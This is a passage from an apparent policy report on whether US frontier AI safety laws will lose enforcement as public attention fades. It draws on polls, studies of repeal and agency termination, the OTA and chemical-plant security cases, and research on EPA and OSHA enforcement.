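In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the environment, pollution and climate change together get about 1 per cent in 2026. Downs was right that attention would fall. He also held that a problem keeps more attention afterwards than it had before the public discovered it, but the poll can hardly test this, because 1 per cent is too close to the handful of people who might have named smog in 1960. The Clean Air Act has still survived. A major law can evidently last for decades when almost nobody names its subject as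 the country's main problem, though this one gained its own agency and lawsuits by private citizens, which many laws lack.

### How many Americans have AI on their minds

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and people may give more than one. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone. Of these, 28 per cent named an economic problem, 28 per cent the government or poor leadership, and 12 per cent immigration. Gallup has no category for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero from May to July and was 1 per cent from August to October.

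In a sample of that size, 1 per cent is twelve people. A rise from almost nobody to twelve could be chance in any single month, though three months in a row make a real rise slightly more believable. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but in July only 1 per cent named unemployment or jobs for any reason.

Americans express strong views on AI when pollsters raise it. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers fear technology could make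 their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Election polls were similarly mixed. In an Associated Press survey of more than 100,000 voters in all fifty states (WHYY, *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump*, 2026), about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The CBS News exit poll (2026) had the same top two issues. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

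Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, drew much more public attention than AI did. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give figures from an NBC exit poll that asked voters directly how much data centres had mattered to their vote. The results below range from 1 to 76 per cent, although pollsters collected them all within about two months.

| Question | Answer | Reported by |
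|---|---|---|
| The country's most important problem, without a list | 1% named computers or technology | Gallup |
| What drove your vote | 1% AI | Mills |
| How much data centres mattered to your vote | 23% crucial, a further 33% a major factor | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| A new data centre in your community | 76% would oppose it | Nazzaro and Frazin |

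The differences come mostly from what people had to compare in each question. In the first two rows, they ranked AI against everything else, so these questions measure attention in Gupta and Jenkins-Smith's sense. In the last two, they were given the subject and asked for their view of it, so these measure opinion. The middle row is harder to interpret, because someone can call five different things crucial to the same vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is weak confirmation, because the two networks have long shared an exit poll and the figures probably come from the same interviews.

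Mills also reports that voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. This supports the earlier point that a public vote draws on opinion even when attention is slight. A legislature that voted to repeal an AI safety law might meet similar opposition.

Much of the opposition to data centres, though, is what one would expect towards any large, noisy building that uses a lot of water and power, so it should not be taken as support for safety laws. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent gave environmental reasons, 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed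 a general distrust of AI and its industry. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, had reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, with 48 per cent of all Americans strongly opposed.

### Where AI stands in the cycle

Public interest in AI has risen and fallen before. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles. They found that coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though fears about losing control of AI and about its effect on work had grown in the later years. Their data end well before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover current attention. The data also reflect interest in a promising technology more than alarm about a public problem, and Downs's cycle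 starts only with alarm.

The 2026 polls do not fit any one of Downs's stages. A clear majority worried about the pace of AI development, which looks like alarmed discovery, but attention on Gallup's question looks like the pre-problem stage. Downs expected confidence alongside the alarm, but few Americans in the October survey thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

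Downs's model assumes a peak in public attention, and by Gallup's measure AI has not had such a peak. This weakens a simple prediction from the model that AI laws will fade. Probably not many more people were naming AI when legislatures passed the first frontier AI laws. If so, the laws resulted more from the efforts of legislators, experts and campaigners than from mass alarm, and there was no mass attention to lose. The laws could still lose the attention of legislators and reporters. That might happen after only a few retirements and reassignments, and national polls would show little sign of it.

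If about six in ten adults work, the 27 per cent of workers who fear for their jobs are about 16 per cent of adults, just above Downs's usual limit of 15 per cent for the minority that suffers from a problem. The share who have actually lost work to AI must be smaller. But a large rise in job losses would break Downs's condition, and AI would start to resemble the economy, which never leaves the list of public concerns.

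Daily use seems to make public attention more likely to fade. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day has a reason to dislike costly restrictions, just as Downs's drivers did. Familiarity may also make the product boring, so people would lose interest sooner. Daily use could keep the issue out of Downs's cycle only if it regularly caused trouble that users noticed themselves.

Repeated incidents are a better reason to expect AI to be an exception, because they can keep a subject exciting. Peters and Hogwood similarly thought that crises such as wars and energy shortages would not go through the cycle in the usual way, since events keep drawing attention back to them. Much depends on how often incidents occur. Suppose each one adds one unit of attention, and attention halves every three months. With an incident every three months, attention settles into a range between one and two units.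 With one a year, it falls to about 0.07 units before the next. Occasional oil spills, for example, did not keep the environment near the top of the list of public concerns in the 1970s. Repetition may also make each incident add less attention than the last, in which case attention will decline even with an incident every three months.

### Whether attention to AI will last

Public attention to AI may fall because it has to compete with concern about the economy. Between January and July 2026, the share of Americans who named an economic problem ranged from 25 to 37 per cent. Some of the opposition may also end because it succeeds. People who have voted to keep a data centre out of their county have less reason to follow the subject, as Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance would predict. Party conflict also drew some of the attention in 2026, when President Trump supported data centres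 and Democrats gained by opposing them. Now that Democrats have won Congress, some of them may prefer to run on something else in two years.

There are good arguments on the other side. An attention level of 1 per cent has very little room to fall, while workers' fears and the number of elected officials with a stake in the subject have both grown. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to winning campaigns, and Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on building them. The researchers in Talking Points Memo think Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda. In their survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation does not prove that the issue changed votes, but politicians may act on it anyway. *How AI Backlash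 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups backing AI-friendly candidates struggled to win despite heavy spending.

People near a data centre also have regular reminders of it. They hear the noise every night and get an electricity bill every month, whether or not the centre has raised it. These reminders may well make attention to data centres last longer than attention to AI in general.

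AI will probably stay in politics for some years as a question of jobs, electricity and land. The duties in the frontier AI laws are much more likely to lose public attention, because a missing safety plan doesn't raise anyone's monthly bills. Data centres may even draw legislators' attention away from those duties. A state senator with little time for AI and many constituents angry about a substation is unlikely to ask the attorney general how many safety plans her office has read.

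## How often laws are repealed, amended or left without money

After a law loses public attention, legislators can still vote to repeal it, amend it or stop funding it, and those votes are recorded. Political scientists have counted these outcomes for American federal laws, programmes and agencies, in one case over 135 years. None counted laws that went unenforced without such a vote, but their figures give a rough idea of how likely repeal, amendment and loss of funding are.

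### Repeal

Congress rarely repeals major laws. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. They modelled their catalogue on other scholars' lists of landmark laws, so which repeals count as major is partly a matter of judgement. Their examples include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

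The chance that any one major law would be repealed also depends on how many were in force. Congress repealed about 0.66 major laws a year. If 200 were in force in a typical year, each had about a 0.3 per cent chance of repeal a year, or 3 per cent over ten years. If there were only 50, the ten-year chance was about 12 per cent. Both 200 and 50 are guesses, but 50 is probably much too low, because the political scientist David Mayhew listed 267 important laws passed from 1947 to 1990 alone.

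Repeals come in bursts, so a long-run average is a poor guide to the risk of repeal in any particular year. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), a summary of the same research, describes spikes when the majority party was ideologically united and had come to power after a long time in the minority. According to LegBranch, repeal also becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart.

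Even favourable conditions may not be enough to repeal a law. By 2017 Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. They then controlled Congress and the presidency but still failed to repeal most of it. Ragusa and Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse* opens with this puzzle. By contrast, Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare reform after a year, even though the same party controlled both chambers throughout. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* points out that this case does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal.

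A count of major repeals can also miss the loss of important parts of a law. Scheffler (2024) describes "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, provisions that Congress or the courts removed or cut back, some before they took effect and some with very little publicity. In 2013, for example, Congress abolished the Act's long-term care insurance scheme before it had enrolled anyone. An AI law could lose its requirements for incident reports or audits in the same way, perhaps through a few lines in a budget bill, without being counted as repealed.

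### Amendment

Congress changes some major laws soon after passing them and leaves others as written for decades. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) argues that the difference depends partly on politics at the time of enactment, especially whether the parties shared control of the government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. If this is right, part of the risk that a law will be changed is set when it passes, regardless of later shifts in public attention.

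However, Maltzman and Shipan study amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, for instance, it added a programme against acid rain. A rate of amendment therefore does not measure how often laws are weakened. To estimate that, someone would have to read each amendment and judge its effect.

### The death of programmes and agencies

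Programmes and agencies disappear much more often than major laws do. A federal programme is a smaller unit than most statutes. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found remarkably high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. These changes were more frequent when control of Congress had switched parties.

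Programme deaths also rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration. Some of the work may have continued under another name, since Congress merged dozens of grants into nine larger ones in 1981. The high overall rate is hard to apply to a disclosure law because it combines outright elimination with cuts and alterations, and a programme with a smaller budget may still be doing most of its job.

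*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) is more useful for estimating a yearly risk. Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 were gone by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each year an agency existed, so about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended in an average year.

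Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that were only renamed or were moved whole into a larger agency. Peters and Hogwood would have classed many of his terminations as successions. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis says agencies' functions are usually transferred like this. His 3.8 per cent is therefore much too high as an estimate of how often the government abandons a duty.

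Earlier work overstated how long agencies last. As Lewis describes it, Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. But Kaufman used agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those years. Anyone who judges how long technology laws last by the well-known ones still in force will make the same mistake.

Politics strongly affected an agency's chances of survival. Lewis found that the risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher under a president from the party that was out of power when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared control. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive created on its own.

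The risk was highest after a complete change from unified control by one party to unified control by the other. Lewis reports that this raised the risk by 236 per cent, but he seems to have added percentage effects that his model multiplies. His coefficients imply that the risk was nearly five times as high as under a divided government with no change of party.

An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. Downs wrote in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. But Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predict that the risk does not simply fall with age, because politicians terminate an agency only after they have learnt about it. If so, a quiet first few years would be weak evidence that an enforcer is safe from termination. Carpenter and Lewis also predict that agencies are least likely to close when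 deficits are high, since closing one costs money. An agency might still lose half its staff in a budget crisis, but Lewis's data, like Peters and Hogwood's, would not show it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the effects of new technologies. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office published about 750 reports over about two decades, on subjects such as acid rain and the accuracy of lie detectors. By the end it cost about $20 million a year.

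In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years, and the Senate as well. They had promised to cut government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment was easy to cut because it was small and few people outside Congress depended on it. Critics also complained that its reports took too long to be useful in current debates. The House at one point voted to continue some of the office's work with less money, but the final budget paid only for closing it, and it shut at the end of September 1995.

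Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment. A list of repeals would therefore leave the office out, although Lewis counts it as terminated in 1995. Reopening it would require money and a board but no new law, and supporters have tried several times to get the money. In 2019, almost 25 years after the office closed, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not include the money. By then the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had taken on some of the office's work, which weakened the case for reviving it.

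Legislators argued about the closure in public and deliberately chose it. Neglect played little part, so the case belongs under loss of funding. A state legislature could remove the enforcer of an AI law in the same way, unless an attorney general paid for the work from a general budget with no separate line to cut.

### The chemical-plant security programme

In 2006, five years after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Under the resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), plants that held certain dangerous chemicals had to report them. If the department judged a plant to be high-risk, its owners had to write a security plan and let inspectors check it. By 2023, about 3,200 plants were classed as high-risk.

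The original authority was due to expire after three years. Congress kept extending it, often for a year at a time, and in 2014 passed a fuller law with a four-year limit. Further extensions took the programme to July 2023. That month the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, and the main chemical industry association wanted the programme to continue. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Congress left for the summer, and the authority expired on 28 July.

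The department could then no longer require plants to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and inspections under the programme stopped. The department could only offer advice to owners who wanted it. The regulations remained in print but had no legal force. Two years later Congress had still not renewed the programme.

A sunset makes a law easier to end, because a senator who dislikes the law may only have to delay its renewal rather than find majorities in both chambers to repeal it. Low attention made delay easier in this case, since few voters knew that the programme existed and leaders had more urgent uses for time on the Senate floor. The programme lapsed although a majority in Congress had not turned against it, and the cause was not the industry lobbying that Coffee's theory would lead one to expect. An AI law with a sunset could end the same way, even with broad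 support.

### Programmes that outlive their authorisation

Many federal programmes continue for years after their authorisation of appropriations expires. Congress may pass such an authorisation, often covering only a few years, to advise the committees that write the budget how much money to provide. It usually decides separately what a programme may do and how much money it gets, and the programme's legal powers normally remain after the authorisation expires. House and Senate rules may then restrict members from considering money for the programme, but Congress often waives those rules.

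The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identifies 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 budget year began. The office matched 512 of them to 2026 appropriations worth $494 billion. It could not match the other 935, but some of those programmes may have money too, since budget laws often lack the detail needed to link funding to a specific authorisation.

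In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, the office estimated that 49 per cent of the expired authorisations had ended at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980. Programmes whose authorisations had expired more than ten years earlier received $320 billion of the $516 billion appropriated that year for programmes with expired authorisations. The office cautions that its counts involve judgement and are not precise.

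The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* criticises Congress for funding programmes without reviewing them. Its examples include the FBI and NASA, which are clearly still active, and the National Endowment for the Arts, whose authorisation expired in the 1990s and which received $207 million in a recent budget. A missed renewal date is therefore weak evidence that a law has lost its force. Its effect depends on whether the date limited the enforcer's powers, as it did for chemical plants, or only the advice on its budget.

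### Why federal rates may not fit state laws

Most frontier AI laws in the United States are state laws, and the political conditions in these studies work differently in the states. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. Repeals should be less common where one party keeps control for decades, because the changes in party control that raised the risks for federal laws seldom happen there. But a party with full control can easily amend its own law if firms persuade its leaders, and most state senates have no equivalent of the sixty-vote threshold that stops many bills in the US Senate.

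Lewis's rate for agencies is even harder to apply to a law of this kind. State constitutions generally provide for an attorney general, so the office that enforces the law is very unlikely to close. The part at risk may be a group of three or four lawyers within that office. Lewis left out federal offices too small to appear in the government's handbook, which would probably have excluded a group that size.

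Nearly every state has to balance its budget, so a recession can force cuts within months, and the prediction that high deficits protect agencies may not hold for state agencies. Congress can also preempt state laws, a risk that federal laws do not face. The studies of federal statutes do not estimate that risk.

The studies of repeal and amendment cover major laws, and a disclosure law that applies to ten firms is minor by comparison. Opponents have less reason to spend a year trying to repeal it, but it also has fewer defenders if someone attaches its repeal to a larger bill. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

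### Competing risks

A law that faces several risks at once can meet only one of them first. Statisticians call these competing risks. Suppose that a law has a yearly fading rate of 0.08 and a yearly repeal rate of 0.02. Both rates are invented, and both stay constant over time. The chance that one or the other has happened within t years is

1 − e^(−(0.08 + 0.02)t).

After ten years, the chance that a law has faded or been repealed is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. Fading makes up four-fifths of the combined rate, so it comes first in about 51 per cent of cases and repeal in about 13 per cent. The law is still working in the remaining 37 per cent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

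Calculating each risk separately would give 55 per cent for fading and 18 per cent for repeal. Those figures are too high because a repealed law can no longer fade, and a law that has faded can no longer be repealed while it is working. Protecting a law against repeal therefore gives it more time to fade. If repeal became impossible and nothing else changed, the chance of fading within ten years would rise from 51 to 55 per cent.

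The results depend heavily on the rates, as a few other invented combinations show:

| Yearly rates | Faded first | Repealed first | Preempted first | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading 0.08, repeal 0.02 | 51% | 13% | – | 37% |
| Fading 0.08, repeal 0.003 | 54% | 2% | – | 44% |
| Fading 0.02, repeal 0.02 | 16% | 16% | – | 67% |
| Fading 0.08, repeal 0.02, preemption 0.05 | 41% | 10% | 26% | 22% |

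In the first row, about 87 per cent of such laws would have avoided repeal, but about 58 per cent of those (51 out of 87) would have faded, assuming that nobody repealed a law after it had stopped working. Counting only repeals could therefore make the laws seem to be doing well when many had faded.

The studies support only a rough estimate of the repeal rate and no estimate of the other rates in the table. With 200 major laws in force, Birkhead and Ragusa's count implies a repeal rate of about 0.003, as in the second row, so the 0.02 in the first row is probably too high for a major federal law. Lewis's rate of 0.038 for agencies does not belong in the fading column, because the end of an agency is a recorded event and someone else often takes over its duties. Estimating a preemption rate would require studies of conflicts between Congress and the states.

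Nobody has measured the fading rate. Researchers would need to list laws as legislatures passed them, so that forgotten ones stayed in the sample, and then apply the test for a faded law to each one every year. Constant rates are also unrealistic, because a change of governor, for example, might raise several risks at once. The true fading rate for a disclosure law could be 0.02, which would make fading unusual within ten years, or 0.2, which would make it the normal outcome.

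## Whether enforcement follows budgets, politics and press coverage

The rate at which laws fade is unknown, but researchers have tested parts of the process that would make them fade. Some tracked monthly enforcement while presidents replaced agency heads and cut budgets. Others looked at how firms behaved after a local newspaper closed or a regulator publicised a violation nearby. Such studies support Downs if they show that enforcement fell because the public lost interest. A fall after an election is much weaker support, since the new officials may know the law well but dislike it.

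### Clean-air enforcement under Reagan

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and set out to reduce regulation. EDGI's *EPA Under Siege* (2023), a critical history by researchers who monitor American environmental policy, calls his first years in office the greatest exception to decades of bipartisan support for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The administration put Anne Gorsuch, a critic of federal "overreach", in charge of the agency and broke up its Office of Enforcement.

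According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA's operating budget fell 15 per cent in fiscal 1982, which began in October 1981, and the agency proposed to cut another 12 per cent in 1983. Together, these cuts come to about 25 per cent before inflation. The administration's 1984 request would have given the EPA's main operating programmes about 44 per cent less money than in 1981, after inflation, and 29 per cent fewer full-time staff.

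The political scientist B. Dan Wood tested whether enforcement fell as well. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, studied how vigorously the EPA enforced air-pollution law between 1977 and 1985. He used Box-Tiao models, which describe how a series normally moves from month to month and then estimate whether it shifted after an event with a known date. In a common version, the shift t months after the event is

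ω(1 − δ^t) / (1 − δ),

where ω is the change in the first month and δ is the share of each month's shift that carries over to the next. Suppose ω is −10 cases and δ is 0.5. Enforcement is then down by 10 cases in the first month, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and the drop levels off at 20. The model therefore estimates both how large a change was and how long it took.

Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, describes two monthly series. One counted the EPA's air-quality monitoring and the other its actions against polluters. The notes give roughly this sequence:

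| Event | Date | What enforcement did |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan takes office | January 1981 | Rose at once |
| His appointees take over the agency | Next several months | Stayed high |
| The budget cut takes effect | October 1981 | Fell |
| Gorsuch resigns under pressure from Congress | March 1983 | Returned at once to 1980 levels, then kept rising |

On this account, enforcement fell about eight months after the change of president and recovered about seventeen months later. It apparently rose in early 1981 because staff wanted to bring cases while they still could. This is consistent with Wood's published conclusion that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has substantial resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even move in the opposite direction to what its political superiors want.

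According to Wikisum, the EPA's resistance disappeared when Wood converted his monthly data to annual data. Averaging over the year hid a few months of extra cases, so the agency seemed to have obeyed the president. Any study of an AI law that relies on an enforcer's annual report would have the same problem.

It is less clear why the budget mattered. With less money, the agency could afford fewer inspections. But Congress had approved the cut, so staff could also have taken it as a sign that nobody in power would defend them, which is how Wikisum explains part of the fall in enforcement. The recovery supports the second explanation. Enforcement rose in the middle of a budget year, when the agency had almost no new money, and Gorsuch's successor did not take office until May. The staff evidently had some unused capacity, and the main change in March was in the political pressure on them.

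The episode does show that attention can increase enforcement, because the congressional investigations that drove Gorsuch out also put the EPA in the news. It offers less support for the claim that enforcement falls when attention does. Americans had largely stopped naming pollution as a top national problem years before 1980, yet enforcement that year was high enough to serve as the benchmark for recovery. Enforcement continued to grow afterwards. Administrative actions under six major environmental statutes increased from 864 in 1982 to 3,885 in 1988, with much of the growth in programmes for toxic and hazardous substances. Starting from the low point of 1982 exaggerates the increase, but if enforcement faded as the public lost interest, it should not have increased at all.

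None of these counts measures compliance, and an agency can be busy while still missing most violations. In 1979, before any of the cuts, federal auditors estimated that only 3 per cent of the pollution sources officially listed as fully compliant with air limits actually were.

### New bosses at seven agencies

The EPA's staff may have been unusually determined. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, applied a similar approach to seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They tracked each agency's output over time to see whether it responded to new appointees, budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. All seven agencies responded, and appointments mattered more than any of the other tools, including budgets.

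This seems to conflict with the clean-air study, in which enforcement stayed high for months under hostile appointees and fell only when the budget did. Both results can be true if most agencies lack the EPA's combination of resources and zeal. The results may also differ because the effect of a new agency head can be measured from the day they start, which makes it easier to detect than the effect of a budget that shrinks a little each year.

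This kind of research is generally weak at detecting a gradual fading of enforcement. Its models are built to find shifts after dated events, such as appointments, elections and scandals. If an office brings two fewer cases every year because nobody asks about its work, the model is likely to treat the decline as the normal trend of the series. Wood and Waterman therefore give good evidence that politics changes enforcement, but almost none on whether loss of interest does.

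Recent federal cases have the same limitation. The stop-work order at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came in February 2025, within weeks of a new president taking office. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces privacy and consumer-protection law against technology companies. Both were deliberate decisions by the new administration, and the press covered both. If either agency enforced less afterwards, that would fit Wood and Waterman's findings well, but it would not show that the public had lost interest in banks or technology companies.

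The Office of Surface Mining, which Congress created in 1977 to regulate coal mines, fits Downs's model more closely. It gradually softened its approach after its first two years. This apparently began before Reagan's appointees arrived and made much more drastic changes, so his election cannot explain the initial softening. Public boredom is one possible cause, but mine owners and coal states had also fought the law from the start, and inspectors may have become more lenient as they got to know the operators. The office was never very severe, since it imposed fairly small fines and collected only 20 per cent of the total.

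The two causes can also work together. A new government that wants less enforcement can more easily cut an office that the public has forgotten, and officials who plan such cuts presumably take this into account. In that case, low attention removes a reason to hold back but does not reduce enforcement by itself. Gorsuch's resignation suggests that an office can quickly regain protection if Congress takes an interest.

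### When a local newspaper closes

Attention is hard to study because it usually changes along with other things. When the press loses interest in a type of pollution, for instance, the pollution may also have declined. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, avoided this problem by studying the closure of US daily newspapers. A newspaper usually closes because it has lost advertising and readers, not because conduct at local factories has improved.

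Heese and colleagues collected violations that 44 federal agencies had penalised between 2000 and 2017. Their main sample has 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities, such as plants, shops and warehouses, owned by publicly listed companies. In this period, 33 newspaper closures affected 1,357 of the facilities. For each of these, they compared the three years before the closure with the three years after it, then subtracted the change over the same period at facilities that had not lost a newspaper. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups.

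After a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. The increase was concentrated in places with few other newspapers and at the facilities of larger and better-known companies, which reporters are more likely to cover. A struggling local economy could have both closed the newspaper and led firms to cut corners. To rule this out, Heese and colleagues looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, and again found more violations. When they assigned false closure dates at random a thousand times, the effect disappeared.

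The gap between 1.1 and 15.2 per cent seems to mean that violations became more serious, as Heese and colleagues interpret it, but it could also come from their scale. Because most facilities have no violation in a given year, the researchers added one to each count and each dollar total before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from no violations to one counts as 0.69, while going from no penalty to the median penalty of about $15,000 counts as 9.6. If 16 more facilities in every thousand received one ordinary penalty each year, the averages would rise by about 0.011 for violations and 0.15 for penalties, close to both published results, without any violation being worse than before. Facilities averaged 0.16 violations a year, so this would mean about 10 per cent more violations, a moderate effect that is larger than the headline figure of 1.1 per cent.

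The main weakness is that the data include only violations that an agency detected and punished. If closures had made agencies less active, recorded violations would have fallen even as firms behaved worse. Data on toxic releases partly avoid this problem because plants report the releases themselves. At the 862 facilities with data, releases rose by about 18 per cent after a closure, although a toxic release is not necessarily illegal.

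Heese and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no significant change in inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, after a newspaper closed. This is the most useful result for the fading argument, because it means firms broke the law more often even though at least one important enforcer was as active as before. In the earlier expected-penalty example, the closures seem to have reduced the reputational loss, R, and left the chance of a penalty, p, roughly unchanged.

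Less press coverage can weaken compliance directly, but here it did not lead OSHA to enforce less. The test is limited because OSHA gets its direction and funding from Washington and has little reason to care about one county's newspaper. An elected state attorney general might react more.

### What a press release can do

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 in most of the country, or $45,000 elsewhere. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity, with a method called regression discontinuity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release. If workplaces near the first then comply better than those near the second, the publicity is the likely reason.

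A draft of Johnson (2017) reports that a press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 per cent. The published version concludes that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft's conservative figure was at least 40, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

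This result is attractive for an agency with little money. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 per cent of American workplaces in 2016. A press release costs almost nothing and reaches employers who may never see an inspector.

Bad publicity has little effect on a firm, though, if the people who read it can't penalize the firm. Johnson found no improvement in areas where trade unions were weak. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) adds that the effect of publicity was larger in areas with strong local newspapers. He attributes the effect to employers' fear that workers will respond to the information, for example by demanding higher pay or leaving.

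The effect may also wear off. In early estimates, it weakened the longer the policy had been running, as one would expect if the news lost its novelty.

Johnson can observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, and those differ from workplaces in general. Another difficulty with the study is that a press release may raise p as well as R, because a manager who reads about a $70,000 fine nearby may conclude that an inspector will visit him next. The difference between strong and weak union areas suggests that workers matter a great deal, but it does not rule out an effect on p.

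The study is also about publicity that an active regulator created by inspecting workplaces, imposing fines and writing press releases. It shows how a regulator can make up for low public attention, but a regulator that has stopped opening cases has nothing to publicise.

### A small office and ten large firms

These studies cover agencies that have hundreds or thousands of staff and, in OSHA's case, oversee millions of workplaces. The enforcer of a frontier AI law may be a few lawyers who oversee about ten developers, and some of the results change at that scale.

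Political control is probably stronger in a small attorney general's office than at a large federal agency. The EPA's staff held out for months because there were many of them, with their own budgets, procedures and cases already under way. An attorney general who dislikes an AI law can reassign three lawyers in an afternoon. If appointments were the most effective tool of political control at large federal agencies, the choice of one official probably matters even more in a small office. Enforcement is therefore more likely to drop sharply after an election, which would differ from the slow decline that Downs's model suggests.

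Small losses of staff also do more damage to a small office. Suppose the office has four lawyers, and an investigation of a large developer occupies two of them for a year. It can run two such investigations at once. If one lawyer leaves, it can run only one, so a 25 per cent cut in staff halves its capacity. The lawyer might simply resign and not be replaced. Public boredom with the issue could plausibly matter here, since a head of department with many vacancies will fill the ones that people ask about first.

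Publicity has less effect when there are few firms to deter. In his slides, Johnson estimates that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. At that rate, a press release must influence about 280 workplaces to have the effect of 210 inspections. If there are only ten developers, a press release about one of them can influence at most nine others, which is equivalent to about seven inspections. The developers' lawyers would probably hear about the case even without a press release.

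Employees could make up for some of this. Johnson's results depended on workers with enough bargaining power to react to bad news, and experienced AI researchers have a lot of bargaining power because competitors are eager to hire them. A developer might therefore worry more about what its staff would think of a missing safety plan than about a $1 million fine. This works only if the staff care about the plan, and many of them will know it is missing before any reporter does.

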